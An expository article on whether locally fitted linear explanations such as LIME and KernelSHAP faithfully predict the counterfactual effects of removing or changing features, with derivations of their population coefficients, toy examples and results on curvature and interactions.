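# Whether locally fitted linear explanations faithfully summarise counterfactual feature effects

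## What is a locally fitted linear explanation, and what would make it faithful?

A locally fitted linear explanation is a small linear model that approximates a large, opaque one around a single input. Neural networks and many other machine-learning models compute their outputs through so many steps that inspecting their internals reveals little about why they made a particular prediction. These explanation methods instead alter the input many times, record the model's output each time, and fit a weighted sum of the input's features to the results. Users then read each weight as the effect of one feature on the prediction. The two best-known methods are LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), from 2016, and KernelSHAP, from 2017.

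Marco Tulio Ribeiro, who devised LIME with two colleagues, worked through one such prediction in a blog post, *LIME* (2016). The model was a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote) that sorted newsgroup messages into posts about atheism and posts about Christianity, and it classified 92.4% of its test messages correctly. It gave one message a 0.57 probability of being about atheism. LIME explained that output with a list of six weighted words, including "Host" (0.14) and "NNTP" (0.12), both from the email header. To predict the output without those two words, Ribeiro subtracted their weights, 0.57 − 0.14 − 0.12 = 0.31. He reported that the forest's output on the shortened message was close to 0.31.

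The subtraction uses a weight from the fitted sum to make a prediction about an input that the user has not tried. It worked for this message, but whether it works in general depends on how the method calculates the weights.

### How LIME builds an explanation

In *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin begin by choosing features that a person can understand, which need not be the ones the model computes with. For example, a text classifier may represent words as long lists of numbers, but their method, LIME, describes a text by which words are present. It divides an image into superpixels, which are contiguous patches of similar pixels. Each altered version of the input then corresponds to a mask, a vector *z* in which 1 means a feature is kept and 0 means it is removed. The original input corresponds to the mask of all ones.

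Removing a feature can require a substitute, called the baseline. A word can simply be deleted, but a removed image patch has to be filled with some colour. In *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME)*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) give a worked example for a general audience in which they turn patches of a tree-frog photograph grey. The choice of features also limits what an explanation can express. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that if a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", a list of present and absent patches cannot show that it does so because of the tone.

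LIME next draws masks at random. For each mask, it picks how many features to keep, with every number equally likely, and then picks which ones. The sentence "I hate this movie" might become "I hate movie", "I this movie" or just "I movie", so versions that have lost most of their words turn up about as often as versions that are almost intact. The software converts each mask back into a real input and runs the model on it. In the 2016 experiments on product reviews, LIME used 15,000 altered inputs.

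Each altered input gets a proximity weight, exp(−*D*²/σ²), where *D* is its distance from the original (cosine distance for text, Euclidean distance for images) and σ sets how quickly the weight falls as distance increases. The random draws and the proximity weights together make up the perturbation distribution.

Then comes the regression. The surrogate, the simple model that approximates the complex one, has the form

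*g*(*z*) = *w*₀ + *w*₁*z*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*z*ₙ

and LIME looks for the coefficients *w* that minimise the weighted sum of squared differences between the surrogate's outputs and the model's. It also caps the number of non-zero coefficients at some *K*, since nobody can take in a list of several hundred words. Finding the best *K* features exactly is intractable, so LIME first selects them with the Lasso, a form of regression that pushes most coefficients to zero, and then fits the survivors by least squares.

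The last step is to read the coefficients. Because it is linear, the surrogate's output changes by exactly −*w*ⱼ when feature *j* switches from 1 to 0, whatever the values of the other features. The fit does not guarantee that the original model's output changes by the same amount.

Tables of numbers need an extra step because a salary or an age has no obvious "absent" state. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes how LIME handles this. LIME divides each column into bins, by default at the quartiles of the training data, then picks a bin at random for each column and draws a value inside it. The mask entry is 1 if the new value falls in the same bin as the original, and 0 otherwise. A "removed" salary is therefore a salary outside the applicant's own quartile. The coefficient compares staying in that quartile with leaving it in either direction, which is not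 what most people mean by the effect of salary.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, observed that LIME and five other methods all explain a prediction as a sum of feature contributions, and that LIME's proximity weights and complexity penalty were heuristic choices. KernelSHAP fits the same regression as LIME, but it drops the penalty and chooses weights that make the coefficients equal Shapley values, which are used in game theory to divide a group's earnings among its members.

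### Interventions, effects and two kinds of agreement

An intervention sets one or more features, or internal parts of the network, to chosen values and leaves the rest as they were. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) defines this formally as replacing the rule that normally determines a variable with a constant and letting everything downstream follow. The counterfactual effect of the intervention is the network's output afterwards minus its output before, so a positive coefficient predicts that removing the feature will lower the output. For example, the weight of 0.14 on "Host" predicts that deleting the word will change the output by −0.14.

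A single effect is the effect of changing one feature, and a joint effect is the effect of changing several at once. Users need to distinguish them because a record of single effects can miss what a model depends on. Ribeiro and colleagues saw this in a rival method that greedily removed words one at a time. It did badly on decision trees because changing one word often did not change the prediction. A linear surrogate cannot represent joint effects separately, because the change it predicts from removing several features is always minus the sum of their coefficients.

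Two kinds of agreement between surrogate and network are at issue, and the word "faithful" gets used for both.

Fidelity is agreement between the outputs of the surrogate, *g*, and the model, *f*, on a stated set of inputs. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, writes it as an average squared difference, E[(*g*(*X*) − *f*(*X*))²]. The inputs *X* come from an evaluation distribution that the tester has to specify and that may differ from the one used for the fit. Fidelity does not measure accuracy about the world, since a surrogate with perfect fidelity reproduces all of the model's mistakes.

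It matters in practice which inputs the fit is measured on. Burger trained a small neural network on a synthetic two-dimensional task, chose 50 points where its output was close to one half, and fitted a logistic surrogate around each (a linear formula passed through an S-shaped curve to give a probability). The mean squared disagreement between the surrogates and the network was 0.054 over the whole neighbourhood, but 0.109 within a distance of 0.3 of the point being explained. Only 4.3% of the evaluation points fell that close, so they had little effect on the average. All 50 points lay on the network's decision boundary, and the gap may well be smaller elsewhere. But when few test points fall in the region the user asked about, a good average can hide a poor fit there.

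A surrogate is counterfactually faithful when the effects it predicts agree with the network's actual counterfactual effects for a stated set of interventions. The idea also has support outside work on linear surrogates. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, study the explanations that language models write for their own answers, and propose that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. They compare this to how LIME and SHAP fit a simple model to a complex one over a local region. They also argue that such a test is useful only if the altered inputs are well chosen. In their view, changing one concept at a time does not test whether an explanation captures how concepts combine, so their test inputs differ from the original in up to two features.

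The surrogate's error about an effect equals its error on the altered input minus its error on the original. If its output is 0.05 too high on both inputs, the errors cancel and it gets the effect exactly right. But if deleting a word raises the network's output from 0.50 to 0.53 while the surrogate's falls from 0.52 to 0.50, the surrogate gets the direction of the effect wrong, even though it is within 0.03 of the network on both inputs, which most people would call a good fit. Such errors of direction are most likely when the effect is small. Perfect fidelity on every relevant input, including the original, would guarantee perfect counterfactual faithfulness, but a decent average fidelity score guarantees much less.

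### Three claims of rising strength

People who present a list of weighted words may be making any of three claims, and the newsgroup message can illustrate them all.

The weakest claim is that, for altered versions of this message, the weighted sum stays close to the forest's probability of atheism. This is fidelity, and anyone who can query the model can check it.

A stronger claim is that the explanation predicts the effects of interventions on that same input. Deleting "Host" should then lower the output by about 0.14, and deleting "Host" and "NNTP" together should lower it by about 0.26. Ribeiro's subtraction relies on this claim. A user can test it too, by making the deletions, but has to test it on the deletions that matter, not just on average over thousands of random ones.

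The strongest claim is that the coefficients, pooled over many messages, show what causes the forest's outputs in general, including for messages with no computed explanation. They might show, for instance, that the forest sorts messages by their headers and gives little weight to what the writers argue. To support such a reading, *LIME* reports that the header word "Posting" occurs in 21.6% of the training messages but in only two of those about Christianity. This makes it plausible that the forest came to rely on the word, but the count is evidence about the training data and would be the same for a classifier that ignored the word.

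In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues promised the weakest of these, local fidelity, which means that an explanation should match the model's behaviour near the input. They stated that local fidelity does not imply global fidelity. Their article for general readers gives the example of a model that diagnoses flu. Three highlighted symptoms may describe the model well for patients who resemble the one in question, but probably not for all patients. They also conceded that if a model is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggested estimating the quality of the fit on the sampled inputs and showing the user that estimate. The paper contains no guarantee that a coefficient equals the effect of removing a feature.

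The LIME paper's experiments test slightly more than fidelity. In one, the researchers trained classifiers that used at most ten words for any review, so that they knew which words mattered. They then measured the share of those words that LIME recovered, which was above 90% in every case, and concluded that the explanations were faithful to the models. But this measures only recall, or whether the right words make the list, so an explanation with every sign reversed would have scored just as well.

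Another experiment comes closer to testing counterfactual faithfulness. The researchers marked a random quarter of the features as untrustworthy and recorded whether the classifier's prediction changed when they removed those features. They then checked whether the surrogate's prediction changed when they discounted the marked features that appeared in the explanation. LIME matched the classifiers better than three rival methods did. The experiment tests joint interventions, but only coarsely, because it measures whether the predicted class changes and not how far the output moves. The paper also proposes showing users a small, varied selection of explanations to give them a global understanding of the model, but local fidelity is not enough to provide that.

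### Effects on the output and effects in the world

All three claims are about a model. Users often want to know about something else. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, give the example of a lender whose model computes a score,

salary + 5 × bank balance − $225,000,

and decides by whether the score is positive or negative. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 scores −$25,000, and the lender refuses the loan. Now set the salary input to $85,000 and leave the balance alone. The score rises by $10,000, which is the counterfactual effect of that intervention on the model's output, and the applicant is still well short.

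A real raise of $10,000 would also add $3,000 to the balance, because people in the example save 30% of their salary. The model's coefficients are 1 for salary and 5 for the balance, so the score would rise by $25,000 and reach the threshold. Because the model is linear, a surrogate could match its coefficients exactly and predict the effect of every input change on the output. But an applicant who used the surrogate to predict the effect of a raise would still get the wrong answer, because it leaves out how households save, which can't be learned by querying the model.

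The lender's decision also differs from what the lender presumably cares about, which is repayment. An applicant who temporarily deposited a relative's $5,000 in the account would also reach the threshold, but would be no more likely to repay. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, describe advice of this type as a recommendation to fool the predictor. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) makes the same criticism of existing methods for advising rejected applicants, which typically aim only to change the prediction.

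Researchers disagree about whether to call feature scores causal, and much of the disagreement arises because they don't state which outcome they mean. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, treat a model's inputs as causes of its output, and separate a person's true features from the values entered into the algorithm. On their account, the only causal knowledge needed to work out an input's effect on the output is that the inputs cause the output. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, hold that most such scores are associational and become causal only under assumptions about the process that generated the data. Both positions are reasonable if the first concerns the salary field in a form and the second concerns a person's salary. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) lists confusing the two as a distinct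 failure, in which an explanation correctly identifies causes within the model but wrongly implies that they are causes in the world. From here on, "effect" means an effect on the model's output.

### Three toy networks

Real networks have too many features for anyone to compare a surrogate with the network on every possible mask, but an input with two features has only four masks, which a reader can check by hand. Each feature is either kept (1) or replaced by a fixed baseline (0), and the input to explain is (1,1). Of the three networks below, AND outputs 1 when both features are kept, OR when at least one is, and XOR when exactly one is. Otherwise, they output 0.

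| Mask (feature 1, feature 2) | AND | OR | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1), the input | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (1,0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (0,1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (0,0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

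## What does a fitted coefficient measure, and when does it equal the effect of a feature?

In the AND network, switching feature 1 from removed to kept raises the output by 1 if feature 2 is kept and by 0 if feature 2 is removed. A linear surrogate has a single coefficient for feature 1, so it cannot represent both effects. If all four masks are weighted equally, the least-squares coefficient is the average of the two effects, 0.5.

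In larger networks too, a coefficient is a weighted average of a feature's effects across many settings of the other features, with weights set by the perturbation distribution. The user usually wants to know the feature's effect in one setting, where the other features keep their original values. The coefficient equals that effect if the feature has the same effect in every setting, or if the average happens to match it.

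### Masks: the mean with the feature minus the mean without it

Suppose a method keeps each feature with probability *q*, independently of the others, and fits the surrogate by least squares. As the number of altered inputs grows, each coefficient settles on a fixed value, which statisticians call the population coefficient. For independent features it is

*w*ⱼ = Cov(*f*, *z*ⱼ) / Var(*z*ⱼ).

Write *m*₁ for the network's mean output over masks that keep feature *j*, and *m*₀ for its mean output over masks that remove it. The covariance works out to *q*(1 − *q*)(*m*₁ − *m*₀) and the variance to *q*(1 − *q*), which leaves

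*w*ⱼ = *m*₁ − *m*₀.

The other features follow the same distribution in both groups. Every mask that keeps feature *j* therefore has a partner that differs only in *j*, and the difference in model output between the two is the effect of restoring *j* for that setting of the other features. The difference in means is the average of those effects.

Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, derived the population coefficients for the image version of LIME, which flips a fair coin to decide whether to keep or replace each superpixel. When the proximity weights are nearly flat, a superpixel's coefficient is twice the difference between *m*₁, the mean output with it kept, and the overall mean. Because the coin is fair, the overall mean is halfway between *m*₁ and *m*₀, the mean output with the superpixel replaced, so the coefficient is again *m*₁ − *m*₀.

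The average gives very little weight to the effect the user asked about, that of removing a feature from the intact input. With ten features, the other nine can be present or absent in 512 combinations, all equally likely when fair coins decide which features to keep. The effect on the intact input therefore gets 1/512 of the weight, and the rest goes to effects on inputs that have already lost something. Proximity weights are meant to correct for this, but LIME's default weights for images fall slowly, and a picture that has lost half its superpixels still gets half the weight of the original. In an illustration by Garreau and Mardaoui, LIME divides a photograph into 72 superpixels. By default it draws 1,000 altered images, and the chance that any of them lacks exactly one superpixel is negligible.

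The simple formula needs independent features. The text version of LIME first draws how many words to delete, so a text that has lost one word has probably lost others too, and the regression has to separate their contributions. Mardaoui and Garreau (2021), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, found that for long texts and flat weights, a word's coefficient is roughly proportional to the difference between the mean output when that word is present and the average of the corresponding means for the other words, so it compares the word with the other words in the text as well as with its own absence.

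### Gaussian noise: the average slope

Numerical features don't need a baseline, since a method can alter them by adding random noise. Let the altered input be *x* + *ξ*, where each entry of *ξ* is an independent Gaussian draw with mean 0 and standard deviation *σ*. The population coefficient is then

*w*ⱼ = E[*ξ*ⱼ *f*(*x* + *ξ*)] / *σ*².

Stein's lemma turns this into a statement about slopes. In one dimension, the Gaussian density *φ* satisfies *φ*′(*t*) = −*t* *φ*(*t*)/*σ*², so *t* *φ*(*t*) can be replaced by −*σ*² *φ*′(*t*) inside the integral. Integration by parts then moves the derivative from *φ* to *f*:

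∫ *t* *f*(*x* + *t*) *φ*(*t*) d*t* = −*σ*² ∫ *f*(*x* + *t*) *φ*′(*t*) d*t* = *σ*² ∫ *f*′(*x* + *t*) *φ*(*t*) d*t*.

The boundary terms vanish as long as *f* does not grow extremely fast. Dividing by *σ*² gives *w* = E[*f*′(*x* + *ξ*)]. In several dimensions the same argument applies to each feature, so the vector of coefficients is the mean gradient, E[∇*f*(*x* + *ξ*)]. Another method, SmoothGrad, computes this mean by averaging the network's gradients at noisy copies of the input. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) cites an earlier proof that SmoothGrad and a Gaussian version of LIME give the same explanation in expectation.

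The mean gradient can be far from the gradient at the input. Take *f*(*x*) = *x*³ − 3*x* and explain it at 0. The slope is *f*′(*x*) = 3*x*² − 3, which is −3 at 0. Since the mean of *ξ*² is *σ*², the coefficient is

*w* = 3*σ*² − 3.

For very small *σ* this is close to −3, as it should be. At *σ* = 0.5 it is −2.25, at *σ* = 1 it is zero, and at *σ* = 1.5 it is 3.75. A user could conclude that the feature lowers the output, has no effect or raises it, depending on a setting that explanations often don't mention. Each number is the correct average slope over its own range, and they differ because the curve falls near 0 but rises steeply further out.

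### KernelSHAP and the Shapley average

For *d* features, Lundberg and Lee's KernelSHAP gives a mask that keeps |*z*| of them the weight

*π*(*z*) = (*d* − 1) / [C(*d*, |*z*|) · |*z*| · (*d* − |*z*|)],

where C(*d*, |*z*|) is the number of masks that keep exactly that many features. The formula divides by zero when the mask keeps everything or nothing. KernelSHAP treats these two weights as infinite, which forces the surrogate to match the network exactly on the original input and on the input with every feature removed. The coefficients therefore always add up to the difference between those two outputs.

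With ten features, a mask that keeps one feature and a mask that removes one both have weight 0.1, while a mask that keeps five has weight 1/700. Because the weights are symmetric, an input that has lost nearly all its features counts as much as one that is nearly intact, so "local" is a poor description of the weights.

The Shapley values that these weights produce have an explicit formula. Let *v*(*J*) be the network's output when it keeps the features in a set *J* and replaces the rest. The Shapley value of feature *j* is

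*Φ*ⱼ = Σ [ |*J*|! (*d* − |*J*| − 1)! / *d*! ] · ( *v*(*J* ∪ {*j*}) − *v*(*J*) ),

with the sum running over all sets *J* that leave out *j*. The bracket on the right is the effect of restoring *j* when exactly the features in *J* are present. The factorials equal 1/*d* divided by the number of sets of size |*J*|. So the formula describes a draw in two steps: choose how many other features are present, with every number from 0 to *d* − 1 equally likely, and then choose which ones.

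The Shapley value is the same kind of average as before, with different weights. With ten features, the intact setting now gets 1/10 of the weight, compared with 1/512 under fair coins. This is much better for estimating what removing the feature would do, but nine tenths of the weight still falls on other inputs. The value also depends on what replaces the missing features. Sarpong and Commey distinguish a single fixed baseline from an average over random replacements, and the two generally give different Shapley values. They also note that KernelSHAP matches the exact values in expectation, so a fit to a limited sample of masks also has sampling noise.

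### What the theorems about LIME establish

Damien Garreau and several co-authors have worked out LIME's population coefficients for models simple enough that the right answer is already clear. Their results give reason to trust which features LIME picks out, but much less reason to trust the size of the coefficients.

For tables of numbers, a feature's coefficient compares the function's output when the feature stays in the input's own bin with its output when the feature leaves that bin. In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg analysed a slightly simplified version of LIME with Gaussian data and a linear function. They proved that each coefficient is proportional to the function's slope in that feature, so a feature with zero slope gets a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise. But the constant of proportionality differs between features. When they tested *f*(*x*)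 = 10*x*₁ − 10*x*₂ on an input with ten features, using 10,000 altered inputs per run, the coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1, even though the two slopes have the same size.

The averaging result explains the difference. For a linear function, the mean output inside the bin minus the mean output outside it is the slope times the same difference in the feature's mean. The difference in the feature's mean was about 1.14 for *x*₁ and 0.41 for *x*₂, because the input lay in a different part of each feature's range. Garreau and von Luxburg concluded that users should not read too much into the coefficients' values.

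They also lowered the bandwidth (the distance over which the proximity weights fall off) from 1 to 0.53. The coefficient of *x*₂ fell to zero, while that of *x*₁ did not, even though the function was unchanged and its slope in *x*₂ was still −10. Changing the bandwidth moves the centre of the weighted samples, and at 0.53 the centre coincided with the midpoint of the bin. The samples to the left and right of the bin then balanced, so the mean inside the bin equalled the mean outside.

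Even the surrogate's output at the explained input was wrong. The error was bounded away from zero in general, and over 100 runs it clustered around a non-zero value. For a linear function, the surrogate's output at the input is the function's output at the weighted centre of the input's bins. Taking more samples makes the surrogate's output vary less around that value, but doesn't bring it closer to the function's output at the input itself.

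*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) extended the analysis to the default software and to non-linear models. The default proximity weight depends only on how many features of the altered input fall in different bins from those of the original. At the default bandwidth, an altered input with every feature in a different bin has a weight of exp(−2/3), or about 0.51, compared with 1 for an altered input with every feature in the same bin. The "local" fit is therefore close to an unweighted average over the whole training range. Two inputs that share all their bins also get the same explanation, up to sampling noise.

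With the default weights, the fitted coefficients for a linear function no longer depend on the bandwidth, but they do depend on the number of bins. Suppose a feature's training values are spread evenly from −10 to 10, its slope is 1, and its value in the input is 1. Four equal bins have centres at −7.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 7.5. The input falls in the third bin, so the coefficient is 2.5 minus the average of the other three centres, or about 3.33. With five bins, the centres are −8, −4, 0, 4 and 8. The input falls in the middle bin, whose centre is 0, and the other centres average to 0, so the coefficient is 0. Garreau and von Luxburg saw the same effect in an experiment with ten features, where going from four bins to five pushed all the coefficients close to zero.

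The bandwidth still matters for other models. Varying it for a kernel regressor (a smooth, non-linear model) trained on data about wines changed the sign of at least one coefficient. Mardaoui and Garreau also found a sign change in text, where the coefficient of the word "came" was negative at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2, a range that includes the default of 0.25.

#### Trees and other partition-based models

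Decision trees and random forests split the input space into boxes and output a constant in each one. For these models, Garreau and von Luxburg found that the coefficient of feature *j* is a difference between two weighted averages of the model's output. One average covers the boxes that fall in the same bin as the input for feature *j*, and the other covers the remaining boxes.

A box can line up with the input in one feature and still be far away in the others. Garreau and von Luxburg trained a two-feature tree on a function that was flat except for a single bump. They explained one input near the bump and two that were far from it but shared the bump's bin for the first feature. All three explanations gave the first feature a large coefficient. The tree was flat around the two distant inputs, so small changes to either feature there would have had no effect. Garreau and von Luxburg expect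 such artefacts to be less visible with many features, because boxes then line up less often. They suggest weights based on actual distance as a possible remedy.

For any bounded model, a feature's population coefficient is zero if the model ignores that feature completely. However, the coefficient can also be zero when the model does use the feature, as the five-bin example shows.

#### Text and images

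Mardaoui and Garreau studied a text model that outputs 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". On a review of 35 distinct words, LIME gave sizeable coefficients to those three words and almost nothing to the rest. They considered this a meaningful explanation, and it does identify the words the model uses. But if the review contains all three, deleting any one of them leaves the output at 1, so each word's individual effect is zero. Their coefficients are still positive because LIME averages over shortened reviews in which some of these words have already been removed.

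They also examined linear models that read each word's TF-IDF score, which is high for words that are frequent in a document and rare elsewhere. The software rescales the scores so that each document's vector has length 1. For a long document with no dominant word, a word's coefficient was about 1.36 × (the model's weight for the word) × (its TF-IDF score). If the model reads just one word, deleting that word from the full document changes the output by exactly its weight times its score, so LIME overstates the effect by about a third. This happens because LIME averages over many documents that have lost many words, and the rescaling gives each remaining word in them a higher score.

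Images give a cleaner result. If the model is a weighted sum of pixel values, Garreau and Mardaoui proved that a superpixel's coefficient is

*w*ⱼ = Σ *λ*ᵤ (*x*ᵤ − *b*ᵤ),

where the sum covers the pixels *u* in the superpixel, *λ*ᵤ is the model's weight for a pixel, *x*ᵤ its value and *b*ᵤ its baseline. Replacing the superpixel changes the output by exactly minus this amount. The coefficient equals the effect at any bandwidth, with no stray constant. A superpixel that is already black gets a coefficient of zero under a black baseline, however large the model's weights are there, and this is correct because blacking it out would do nothing.

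Their other test case was a shape detector, which outputs 1 if every pixel in a fixed set is bright and 0 otherwise. If the shape is present and spans *p* superpixels, each of these gets a coefficient of about 1/2^(*p*−1) under a black baseline and flat weights. Restoring one of them changes the output only when the other *p* − 1 are present, which has probability 1/2^(*p*−1) because each is kept independently with probability 1/2. AND is the case *p* = 2. For a shape that spans four superpixels, each coefficient is 0.125, but blacking out any one of the four takes the output from 1 to 0. KernelSHAP would give each 0.25. Both methods find the right superpixels but badly understate the effect of removing one.

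Garreau and Mardaoui compared LIME on real networks with integrated gradients, a method that averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies it by the change in each pixel. They took the five highest-scoring superpixels from each method and measured the overlap, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical lists. The overlap was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer and 0.71 for one with twelve, both on small images. For InceptionV3, a large image classifier, it was 0.35, where chance would give about 0.05. This suggests that LIME's coefficients act partly like average gradients on smooth networks, but less so as the networks become more complex. Even where the lists overlapped, the scores were quite different in size.

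### Conditions under which the coefficient equals the effect

If the network is linear, its gradient is the same everywhere, so averaging doesn't change it. A fit with Gaussian noise returns the network's own weights, which predict the effect of any change. A fit with masks returns each weight times the difference between the feature's value and its baseline, which is the effect of removing the feature. Han and colleagues checked this on a linear regression of life expectancy. SmoothGrad and the plain gradient recovered the weights, while LIME, KernelSHAP and integrated gradients recovered the weights multiplied by the input. Readers who don't allow for this difference may think the methods disagree when they don't. Tabular LIME is the exception, because its bins introduce the arbitrary constants described above.

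#### One linear region of a ReLU network

Many neural networks consist of ReLU units, which output zero when their input is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged. The network computes a single linear function as long as no unit switches between these two states, so its input space divides into regions, each with its own linear function. If the altered inputs used to fit the surrogate and the changed input the user asks about all lie in the original input's region, the surrogate predicts the effect exactly.

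This condition is hard to meet. Gaussian noise is unbounded, so some samples will always cross into other regions, although they may be rare when *σ* is small. Masks move a feature to its baseline, which will usually cross a boundary in a network with many units. A large network can also have very many regions, some of them tiny.

#### Bounded curvature and small changes

Smooth networks allow a weaker guarantee. Suppose the gradient is *L*-Lipschitz, meaning that between any two points it changes by at most *L* times the distance between them, so *L* limits the curvature. Let *δ* be the change to the input, ‖*δ*‖ its length, and *w* the coefficients from a Gaussian fit. The predicted change in output, *w*·*δ*, has two possible sources of error.

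One source of error is that the function bends between *x* and *x* + *δ*. Even a prediction from the exact gradient at *x* can then miss, by at most *L*‖*δ*‖²/2. The other is that *w* is the average gradient over the noise and not the gradient at *x*. By the Lipschitz condition, the two differ by at most *L* times the average length of *ξ*, which is at most *σ*√*d*. Multiplying by ‖*δ*‖ and adding the two errors gives

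|*f*(*x* + *δ*) − *f*(*x*) − *w*·*δ*| ≤ *L*‖*δ*‖ (‖*δ*‖/2 + *σ*√*d*).

The bound shrinks as the change gets smaller but grows with the number of features. With 100 features, a change of length 1 and noise of *σ* = 0.1 per feature, the bend contributes *L*/2 to the bound and the noise contributes *L*, so noise that looks small in each feature accounts for two thirds of the total. Cutting *σ* to 0.05 would make the two parts equal.

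These are worst cases. For a quadratic function, the gradient changes by opposite amounts on opposite sides of the input, and symmetric noise cancels these changes. The coefficient then equals the gradient at any *σ*, and only the error from the function's curvature remains. Some functions have no finite *L*. The slope of *x*³ − 3*x* changes faster the further *x* is from 0, and a ReLU network's gradient jumps at the boundary between regions. For these functions, the bound gives no guarantee unless the samples and the change both stay in a region where *L* is finite.

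A limit on curvature is hard to do without. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of outputs, on a finite random sample of other inputs, that the prediction and the general class of function would otherwise allow. They prove that the gradient at a point is informative if the class has bounded, Lipschitz gradients, and completely uninformative if the gradients are bounded but can change arbitrarily fast. They prove the second result by changing any function in the class within a tiny neighbourhood of the input, so that it has any desired gradient at the input but keeps its outputs at all the sampled points.

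A fit with a fair amount of noise is less sensitive to such tampering than a raw gradient. By the formula for *w*ⱼ above, adding wiggles of height at most *ε* to the network changes each coefficient by at most about 0.8*ε*/*σ*, however steep the wiggles are. This helps on networks with jagged gradients, but it requires a larger *σ*, which loosens the earlier bound. A trained network may be much better behaved than the worst function in its class, but the user needs some evidence of this, beyond the coefficients themselves, before relying on them.

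#### What additivity secures

An additive function is a sum of functions of one feature each, so there are no interactions. With masks and a fixed baseline, this is enough. Each feature takes only two values, its original value *x*ⱼ and its baseline *b*ⱼ, and any function of a two-valued variable is a straight line through two points. The network's output on a mask is exactly

*f*(*b*) + Σ *z*ⱼ [*f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) − *f*ⱼ(*b*ⱼ)],

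however curved the functions *f*ⱼ are. Any set of masks varied enough to determine the coefficients will return the terms in brackets. LIME (without its cap on the number of features) and KernelSHAP then agree, and every single and joint effect of removing features comes out right.

The guarantee covers only replacing a feature with that baseline. The function *x*³ − 3*x* has one feature, so it is trivially additive. If it is explained at 0 with a baseline of 2, the output is 0 with the feature kept and 2 with it replaced. The coefficient is therefore −2, which correctly predicts that replacement raises the output by 2. But changing the input from 0 to 1 lowers the output by 2, so a user who took the coefficient as a general guide to increasing the feature would get the direction wrong. Han and colleagues give a more extreme case, a sum of sine waves that is zero at both the input and the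 baseline. Every coefficient is zero, even though the function could be oscillating rapidly in between.

If random draws from the data replace the missing features, the coefficient of feature *j* for an additive function is *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) minus the average of *f*ⱼ over the data. This is the correct average effect, but a particular replacement can have a different effect, even in the opposite direction. Shapley values recover these contributions exactly for additive models, but Günther and colleagues show that they are completely uninformative about other inputs, in the sense above, when the functions *f*ⱼ are decision trees of unlimited depth.

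### The "no free lunch" theorem

Han and colleagues showed that eight popular explanation methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, all choose a set of altered inputs and find the linear function that best fits the model on them. The methods differ only in which altered inputs they use and how they measure the misfit. Some penalise differences between the outputs of the model and the linear function, and others penalise differences between their gradients.

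The resulting theorem is that no linear explanation can fit well everywhere unless the network is itself simple. Let *D* be the smallest worst-case error that any linear function can achieve over the whole input space. However closely a linear surrogate fits the network on one set of altered inputs, there is another set on which its worst error is at least *D*. By the definition of *D*, every linear function has an error of at least *D* at some input, so any set containing that input will do. If the network is linear, *D* is zero and one explanation can be right for every set.

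On the interval from −2 to 2, every straight line misses the curve *x*³ − 3*x* by at least 2 somewhere. The flat line at zero has the smallest worst error, 2, but it predicts that a small change at 0 has no effect, when the slope there is −3. The tangent at 0, −3*x*, is accurate to within 0.001 for inputs up to 0.1 away, but at *x* = 2 it gives −6 where the true value is 2.

The theorem is weaker than its name suggests, because the bad region may be far from the input and contain no change that anyone would want to ask about. An explanation may therefore be excellent for every change a particular user has in mind. The theorem also concerns errors in the surrogate's output, which can cancel when the surrogate predicts an effect. It matters in practice because people may alter an input in very different ways. Han and colleagues trained a neural network to predict life expectancy from 20 features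 of a country, such as economic and health indicators. They explained 100 predictions with several methods, then altered the features that each method had ranked as least important. If the ranking is good, these alterations should barely change the prediction. LIME, KernelSHAP and the other methods that work between the input and a zero baseline did best when they set the features to zero, but SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best when they added Gaussian noise.

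## How do curvature and interactions make the explanation wrong?

A linear surrogate can correctly predict the effect of every change to an input only if doubling a change doubles its effect and the joint effect of several changes equals the sum of their single effects. Curvature breaks the first condition and interaction breaks the second. In both cases the fit returns a list of coefficients that gives no sign of the error.

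### Curvature in a single feature

Many classifiers add up the evidence into a score and pass it through the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The function is steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends, so a confident prediction is saturated, meaning that more evidence hardly changes it. Suppose the score equals the value of a single feature, which is 5. The probability is then 0.993 and the slope is 0.0066. A linear fit with very little noise returns that slope and predicts that lowering the feature to 0 will reduce the probability by 0.03. The actual reduction is 0.49.

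A fit that replaces the feature's value of 5 with a baseline of 0 returns a coefficient of 0.49, which is correct for that replacement. But a user who divides it by 5 to predict the effect of going from 5 to 4 will expect a fall of about 0.10, nearly nine times the true fall of 0.011.

A threshold is harder still for a straight line. Suppose the output jumps from 0 to 1 once the feature has risen by one unit. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation *σ*, the coefficient equals the noise density at the jump:

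*w* = exp(−1/(2*σ*²)) / (*σ*√(2π)).

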